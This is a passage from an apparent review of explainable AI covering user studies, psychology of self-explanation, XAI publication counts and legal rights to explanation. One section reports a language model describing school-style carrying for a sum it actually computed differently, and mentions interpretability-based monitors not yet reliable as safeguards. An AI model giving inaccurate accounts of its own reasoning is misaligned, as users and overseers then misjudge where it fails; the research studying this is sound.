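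One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model wrote before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth group read an argument for the answer, and a fifth read arguments for and against it. The middle column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
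|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong. This was 47 per cent without an explanation, 44 per cent with a one-sided argument and 42 per cent with a reasoning trace, which contradicts their claim that traces and one-sided arguments produced more false trust than no explanation. One-sided arguments did make people accept more wrong answers, but they increased the number of right answers accepted by more.

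False trust was lowest (41 per cent) among people who saw arguments for and against, the only group to accept noticeably fewer wrong answers. This fits the experiment on house prices, in which people did best with evidence for every price. But with 25 people in each group, a difference of six percentage points could be due to chance. People who saw reasoning traces made just as many correct judgments overall, so arguments for and against are the better choice mainly where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

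### People's accounts of their own choices

Miller's proposal takes human explanation as its model, but people are often wrong about why they did something. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported several experiments on this in 1977. In the best known, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

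In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, and some of them learned "ocean–moon". Learning such pairs raised the percentage of students who later gave a related answer, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent, from 10 to 20 per cent. When students were asked why they had thought of Tide, they said that it was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still remember them.

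People also named causes that had no effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with a passage about a baby's messy crib and some without it. The passage made no difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read it thought it had made the scene more moving. Students who had read the shorter version predicted almost the same effect when they saw the missing passage. The students who had read the full scene seem to have reported what would plausibly affect a reader, which someone else could have guessed equally well.

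Nisbett and Wilson name several weaknesses in their evidence. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect. The shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. A word pair may have helped bring Tide to mind without being the main reason for the answer, so the students could have been partly right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stockings experiment against introspection in general misidentify what the shoppers were introspecting about. The experiments show that people can be badly wrong about particular influences, but not how often they are wrong about decisions they thought over carefully.

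In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individual people giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they spotted later or mentioned afterwards, the figure was at most 26 per cent.

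Participants explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. Some of their reasons could only have come from the wrong photograph. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons still fitted the original choice, such as a smile when the face in the swapped photograph was solemn. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. Neither confidence nor detail distinguished the true reasons from the invented ones, though the effect does not show that people's reasons for their real choices are false.

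Malle's reason explanations require people to know their reasons for acting, and many people in these experiments did not. A robot with a log of its goals and sensor readings could explain its actions more accurately than the shoppers did, as long as its explanations come from the log.

### Language models' accounts of their own answers

Language models learned to explain things from text that people wrote, and they can go wrong in much the same way as Nisbett and Wilson's students. The clearest example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal computation of a model called Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the sum 36 + 59. Two processes ran side by side:

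- One estimated roughly how large the sum was and put it near 92.
- The other worked out only the last digit. Since 6 + 9 = 15, the sum had to end in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

That method is correct and would have given 95, but the researchers found that the model used a different one. They suggest that the model learned to describe addition from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of adding during training. A user who read the reply would still have the right answer but could misjudge where the model will fail. A mistake in the rough estimate would make the sum wrong by ten, and the user would have no reason to expect that from the description.

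The example covers only one sum, which an old model answered without showing its working. The researchers' method also replaces parts of the model with an approximation that is easier to read, and they report that it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Counterfactuals are simpler to check because nobody has to look inside the model. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Harry Mayne and colleagues asked language models to make a prediction about a case, then change the case just enough to reverse that prediction. They then tested whether the model made the opposite prediction for the changed case. A counterfactual is valid if the prediction reverses, and minimal if no smaller change would have reversed it.

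Suppose a language model would refuse a loan to anyone with an income below £45,000, and an applicant earns £30,000. If the model's explanation gives £90,000 as enough for approval, the counterfactual is valid but the target is twice as high as necessary. If it gives £32,000, the change is small but she would still be refused. Mayne and colleagues found that when they asked only for a counterfactual, models usually produced valid ones that changed the input far more than necessary. When they asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little to reverse the prediction. The pattern held for several models and datasets. A designer can avoid both failures by having a program search for the smallest change that reverses the prediction, rerunning the model to check it, and using the language model only to phrase the result.

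Some evidence suggests that a model's account of itself can also be useful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this, but not whether the accounts were faithful. Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and guessed how GPT-4 would answer a variation. They then saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and guessed again. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct guesses out of 700, and confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

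The participants' written comments suggest that explanations helped when they contained a criterion that also applied to the new question. An explanation that contained only a plausible detail could draw people away from a correct first guess. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

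Language models that made the same guesses gained far more from the explanations, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But on the questions that people also answered, the models matched people's answers only about 60 per cent of the time, so their gains are a poor guide to what people would learn. Hong and Roth found a small benefit for people and a much larger rise in their confidence, part of which could have come from seeing the question a second time.

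### Translating internal activity into text

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can try to read its reasons from its internal activity instead. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that his team at Anthropic has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into ordinary text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

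A translation of this kind has an advantage over the reply about carrying the one, because it starts from what happened inside the model. But a reader still can't tell from its fluent wording whether it is accurate. Researchers can test it by altering the internal activity it describes and checking whether the output changes as the translation implies. If a translation had said that the model carried the one when adding 36 and 59, they would have found no such step to alter.

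Pafla and colleagues raise a different difficulty. To make a model's internal activity readable, researchers have to compress it into a small number of features or diagrams, and the categories they use may be their own rather than the model's. In the addition example, "the last digit" is a label people gave to a pattern of activity. The label fits well because arithmetic has clear categories. Researchers would find it much harder to tell whether a label such as "distrust of the applicant" fits.

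### An explanation that is true and that people read correctly

Even a true explanation can give people a false idea of the system. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued this in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), using programs that highlight words in a text. Suppose the first part of a program picks a few words from a film review, and the second part decides from those words alone whether the review is positive. The highlighted words seem to be a perfect explanation, since the second part saw nothing else.

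But the first part may already have made the decision and used its selection to pass it on. For example, it could pick a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one. It could also classify a review as positive and then pick "wonderful" to match. A reader who sees "wonderful" highlighted will assume that the program based its decision on that word, as a person would. The highlight correctly shows what the second part received, but it misleads the reader about how the program reached its decision.

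Jacovi and Goldberg therefore require that the explanation correctly describe what caused the output, and that the process be the kind people will think it is when they see the explanation. These requirements address Miller's remark about trust while keeping his interest in psychology, because how people interpret a true explanation determines whether it leaves them with a true belief.

A designer can meet the first requirement by separating two steps, as Hilton's model of explanation does:

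1. **Find the causes.** The program changes the inputs, singly and in combination, reruns the system and records which changes alter the output. This step takes no account of what the user would like to hear.
2. **Choose and phrase.** The program selects from the recorded causes according to the user's question and what she already knows, and puts them into words. It may leave causes out but may not add any.

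In the second step, designers can use the findings on contrast, abnormality and relevance without making the explanation false.

This design can still mislead people. The first step tests only the variables the designer defined. If an image classifier relies on webs in the background and the program tests only legs, wings and eyes, the webs won't appear in the record. The search may also be approximate, because an exact search can take too long.

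In the second step, the explainer can choose a true explanation that suits its own interests. Suppose a model refuses an applicant a loan because of her defaults and her postcode together, and would have approved it if either had been different. If the bank mentioned only the defaults in every such case, each explanation would be true, but no applicant would learn that the postcode mattered. To prevent this, the bank could fix its rule for selecting causes in advance and let an outsider compare its explanations with the full record.

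A language model that phrases an explanation can also add reasons that the system did not use. Given "two recent defaults" as the cause of a credit model's decision, it might write that the defaults "show difficulty managing money", even though the credit model did not use that as a reason. Software can compare each claim in the text with the record and remove any that don't match.

The applicant may also draw a false conclusion from an explanation that passes all these checks, like the woman who mistook the bank's advice about a $14,000 balance for a general rule. Testing the model alone won't reveal such mistakes, so the bank has to ask applicants what they think the model would do in a different case, such as the same balance two years later, and then run the model to check their answers.

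## Surveys, interviews and law: how explanations are made in practice

Few researchers who propose an XAI method test it on the people it is meant for. Published estimates of the share who do range from under 1 per cent to about 30 per cent, and much of the difference comes from the counting methods used.

### Counting tests with people

Miller and colleagues made an early count in 2017. They took the 23 papers on the workshop's reading list, which the organisers had compiled from other researchers' suggestions, so the sample was not chosen to suit the argument. They set aside one review of the psychology of explanation and judged 17 of the other 22 papers to be about XAI. Each paper then received two scores:

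- **Social science.** A paper scored 1 if it cited behavioural research on how people explain things, 2 if it also built its method on that research, and 0 otherwise.
- **Testing.** A paper scored 1 if its evaluation used data from behavioural studies, and 0 otherwise.

Of the 17 papers, four scored 1 for social science and one scored 2, though that one was a survey. Three were reviews or position papers, so they had nothing to test. Four of the other 14 included tests of their work on people.

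Of the 17 papers that Miller and colleagues judged on topic, five drew on social science and four others, including the one on LIME, reported tests with people, according to the scores in the appendix. None did both, although that is what Miller and colleagues were asking for. They do not discuss this lack of overlap, which could be chance with so few papers. The only paper on their list that did both was one they had judged off topic.

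Miller's review helped to make counterfactual explanations popular, so they are a good place to look for progress. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 117 papers, which contained 100 different methods for generating them. Only 36 of the papers included a user study. Researchers tested their own proposed method in 25 of those, and compared it with another method in only seven. The proportion of papers with user studies was falling as the field grew.

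Most of the researchers used calculated measures as proxies for the quality of an explanation, such as how little the input had to change. Keane and colleagues point out that a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two, but makes no sense to a buyer. Researchers also disagreed about how many features an explanation should change. Some papers recommended one or two and others allowed up to 30, usually without asking users.

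*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives the lowest estimate. Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers with XAI terms in the title or abstract. They kept the 253 in which a word such as "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Three people scored each of these papers. Sixteen were off topic, and 128 of the other 237 reported a test with people. Those 128 papers are 0.7 per cent of the 18,254.

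That figure is better read as a minimum. Nobody checked the 18,001 papers that the filter removed, and the filter did not include "user study", probably the most common name for such a test. Suh and colleagues say that even if they had missed nine tests out of ten, the true figure would be only 7 per cent. But *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers from healthcare alone, which makes 128 for all fields look far too low.

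Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to review 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77 per cent as proposing a new method, 56 per cent as claiming to test faithfulness and 11 per cent as including a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent. An error rate of about 12 per cent is large compared with a result of 11 per cent, so the true share of papers with user studies could be noticeably higher or lower. The researchers also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

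| Count | Papers examined | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 from a workshop reading list | 29% |
| Keane and colleagues | 117 on counterfactual explanations | 31% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with XAI terms in the title or abstract | at least 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from machine-learning conferences | 11% |

The samples differ too much to show a trend, but most XAI papers in every sample lacked a test with people. Some of the tests that researchers did run were poor. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report the number of participants, some had only two or three experts as participants, and some just asked people whether the output was explainable.

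None of the later counts repeated the score for social science, so the nearest substitute is a count of citations. Only 11 of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues selected cited the 2017 workshop paper. Six of those 11 reported a test with people, about the same proportion as in the whole group. Researchers who cited the argument for testing were apparently no more likely to test, though 11 papers are too few to be sure, and other researchers may have cited Miller's longer review instead.

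### How practitioners choose and check explanations

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an XAI method. Twenty wanted to increase trust, 20 wanted to understand patterns in their data, and 18 wanted to find faults in a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. (Respondents could choose several answers.)

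Feature attribution was by far the most popular type of method, and its 24 users named 16 different techniques. Eighteen respondents chose their method because it was easy to use or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because of the rigorous research behind it. Psychology seems to have had little influence on these choices. A list of feature scores does not identify the alternative outcome the user had in mind, and it leaves the reader to select the causes.

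Fifteen respondents checked explanations against what experts already knew, and four ran user studies. Eight either did not check faithfulness or assumed it. Relying on expert knowledge is risky when the aim is to find faults in a model, because a faithful explanation of a faulty model will look wrong to an expert.

Fifteen respondents said they had difficulty explaining results to end users, and 15 did not know how to judge the quality of an explanation. But 26 of the 34 had found XAI methods moderately or significantly helpful. People who like these methods may have been more likely to answer the survey, and their satisfaction is weak evidence of how well the explanations served the people who received them.

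### What users ask

Brian Lim and Anind Dey collected questions from people online about imaginary context-aware applications, which respond to things such as the user's location. They sorted the questions into types, including "why", "why not", "how" and "what if". Miller's review cites their work as evidence that people commonly ask "why not", which fits his view that explanations are contrastive.

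In *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Sarah Miller used these types to study commercial products. They listed on cards the questions that existing XAI methods could answer, then asked 20 designers at IBM which of these their users asked and what else users wanted to know.

The interviews produced 170 questions from users, and the cards covered 124 of them. Of the other 46, Liao and colleagues set aside 22 that applied only to a particular product, such as a request for an article summary. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system changes over time, what a term means and what happened to other users. The resulting question bank therefore combines questions that XAI methods can answer with questions that designers remember people asking.

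Designers often gave top priority to questions about why the system had produced a particular output. These questions came up for every product, usually after a surprising result, as Miller's account of contrast would predict. But Liao and colleagues had put "why" and "why not" on the same card to save time, so we can't tell from the ranking how often users had a foil in mind. The designers' complaints are better evidence, since several said the available tools answered "why" but not "why not". One described using LIME to explain a sales forecast for a pair of jeans. LIME attributed the poor forecast to the boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better.

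Users rarely asked "what if" or what would have to change to get a different result. The designers could recall only three such questions, although they thought the answers would be useful. Few products offered such explanations at the time, and people may not ask for something they have never seen. Questions about the system's accuracy repeatedly ranked near the bottom.

Some of the designers' stories fit the idea that an explanation should be judged by what the user will do with it. If a program predicts that a delivery will be late because of the weather, a supply-chain manager can do nothing about it, but a phone call might solve a smaller problem. Another designer worked on a system that recommends medical treatments. Doctors disliked being told how the system had reached its recommendation, so her team showed them statements from medical papers about patients like theirs. This resembles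 Miller's later proposal to give people evidence and let them decide.

Some users did not want more explanation. A designer of another medical product said doctors cared most about not having their work interrupted. Companies also had reasons to say less, such as protecting proprietary data and avoiding legal trouble.

All of this comes from designers at one company reporting what other people wanted. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes interviews with users instead. Nine doctors and research nurses each spent up to an hour discussing a system that predicts harmful events in patients. They said what they would want to ask it, and the design team used their questions to decide which explanations it needed. The group included someone with long experience of AI systems, whose questions may not be typical of hospital staff.

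Paterakis and colleagues have since compiled a bank of 112 questions for domain experts, data analysts and data scientists. It covers the data, the training process and the model's quality as well as its output. They report that engineers often hand over a ranked list of influential variables, when the people making the decision want to know what would happen if they intervened and whether they can trust the data. The bank draws on published research and project experience, so it does not show which questions people ask most.

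A small study, *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to tailoring explanations to the user. Ten beginners and ten experts in machine learning looked at three types of explanation in DashAI, a program for building models without writing code. Beginners tended to rate the explanations higher, and experts more often found them incomplete. The overall difference could be due to chance (p = .08). The study measured satisfaction and whether people completed their tasks, not how well they could predict what the model would do, so the beginners may have been easier to please.

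### A refused phone contract

Legal cases show what happens when someone has a right to an explanation and rejects the one offered. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman in Austria known as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good, which made the refusal more puzzling.

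The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The agency told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. This did not help her, because knowing that facts have equal weight does not show which of them counted against her. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the law. The agency provided nothing further, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already provided enough information.

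CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna asked an expert what the agency had to tell her. The expert said it should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check whether the information was accurate. The Vienna court then referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law but leaves the decision in the case to the national court.

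According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the February 2025 ruling requires the company to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

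CK might want to check her score or to understand why she was refused, and these require different information. With the formula and her values, a mathematician could recalculate her score and catch an error. But CK might still not know why she was refused, just as a user who has the arthropod classifier's whole table may not notice that the number of legs made the difference. If the agency told her that an otherwise identical person at another address would have passed, she would know what to dispute.

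This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. The Court of Justice offered it as one suitable method but did not require it. The court also did not specify which changes a company should mention, so a company could pick one that is easy to describe and leave out one that would be embarrassing.

The words "actually applied" may matter more, because they require a faithful explanation. A company cannot give a more convincing one that misdescribes how it reached the decision. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

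### Duties under the AI Act and American credit law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a similar right against organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

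The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions a loan officer makes after looking at a model's score. It grants a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, so that date may have changed.

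American law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. The official interpretation adds that the lender must give reasons it actually used, may not leave out a principal one, and is unlikely to help the applicant by giving more than four.

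The same interpretation suggests two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. It can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The two methods can give different answers, as these invented scores show:

| | Income | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 25 |
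| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 40 |
| Average of all applicants | 38 | 32 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 15 points behind on payment history and only 5 on income, so the lender would name her payment history. Compared with all applicants, she is 18 points behind on income and 7 on payment history, so it would name her income. As with Hesslow's barn, the cause that stands out depends on the comparison. If someone asks why she was refused rather than approved, the comparison with people who just passed would probably give a better answer.

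### Legal duties and human explanation

These laws match the psychological findings most closely on selection. The American rules call for a few principal reasons, the AI Act for the main elements, and the GDPR for concise information. None requires a company to prefer causes that are unusual or that the applicant can control. This is sensible, because an applicant may have good grounds to object to a factor that is common or that she cannot change, such as her age.

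An explanation of a refusal can contrast it with the obvious foil, approval, but doesn't have to. The Court of Justice's suggestion about different data uses this contrast, as does the American comparison with people who just passed. Still, an American lender can comply without saying how a factor counted against an applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time.

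Tailoring gets even less support from the GDPR, which requires clear and plain language, particularly for children, but does not tell companies to find out what each person already knows. The regulation does provide for some further exchange: in many cases, a person subject to a fully automated decision can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the result. These rights resemble the disputes in Madumal's protocol more than a conversation meant to help someone understand.

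A legal text cannot establish whether anyone understands the explanations. An American lender that sends an applicant four accurate reasons has met its duty even if she misreads all of them. The judges decided without an experiment that most people would not understand a formula, and they were surely right. It is less obvious that CK would understand her score after hearing how different data would have changed it. In the tests with the alcohol app, counterfactual explanations made people only modestly more accurate, and people were more satisfied with them than that gain justified.
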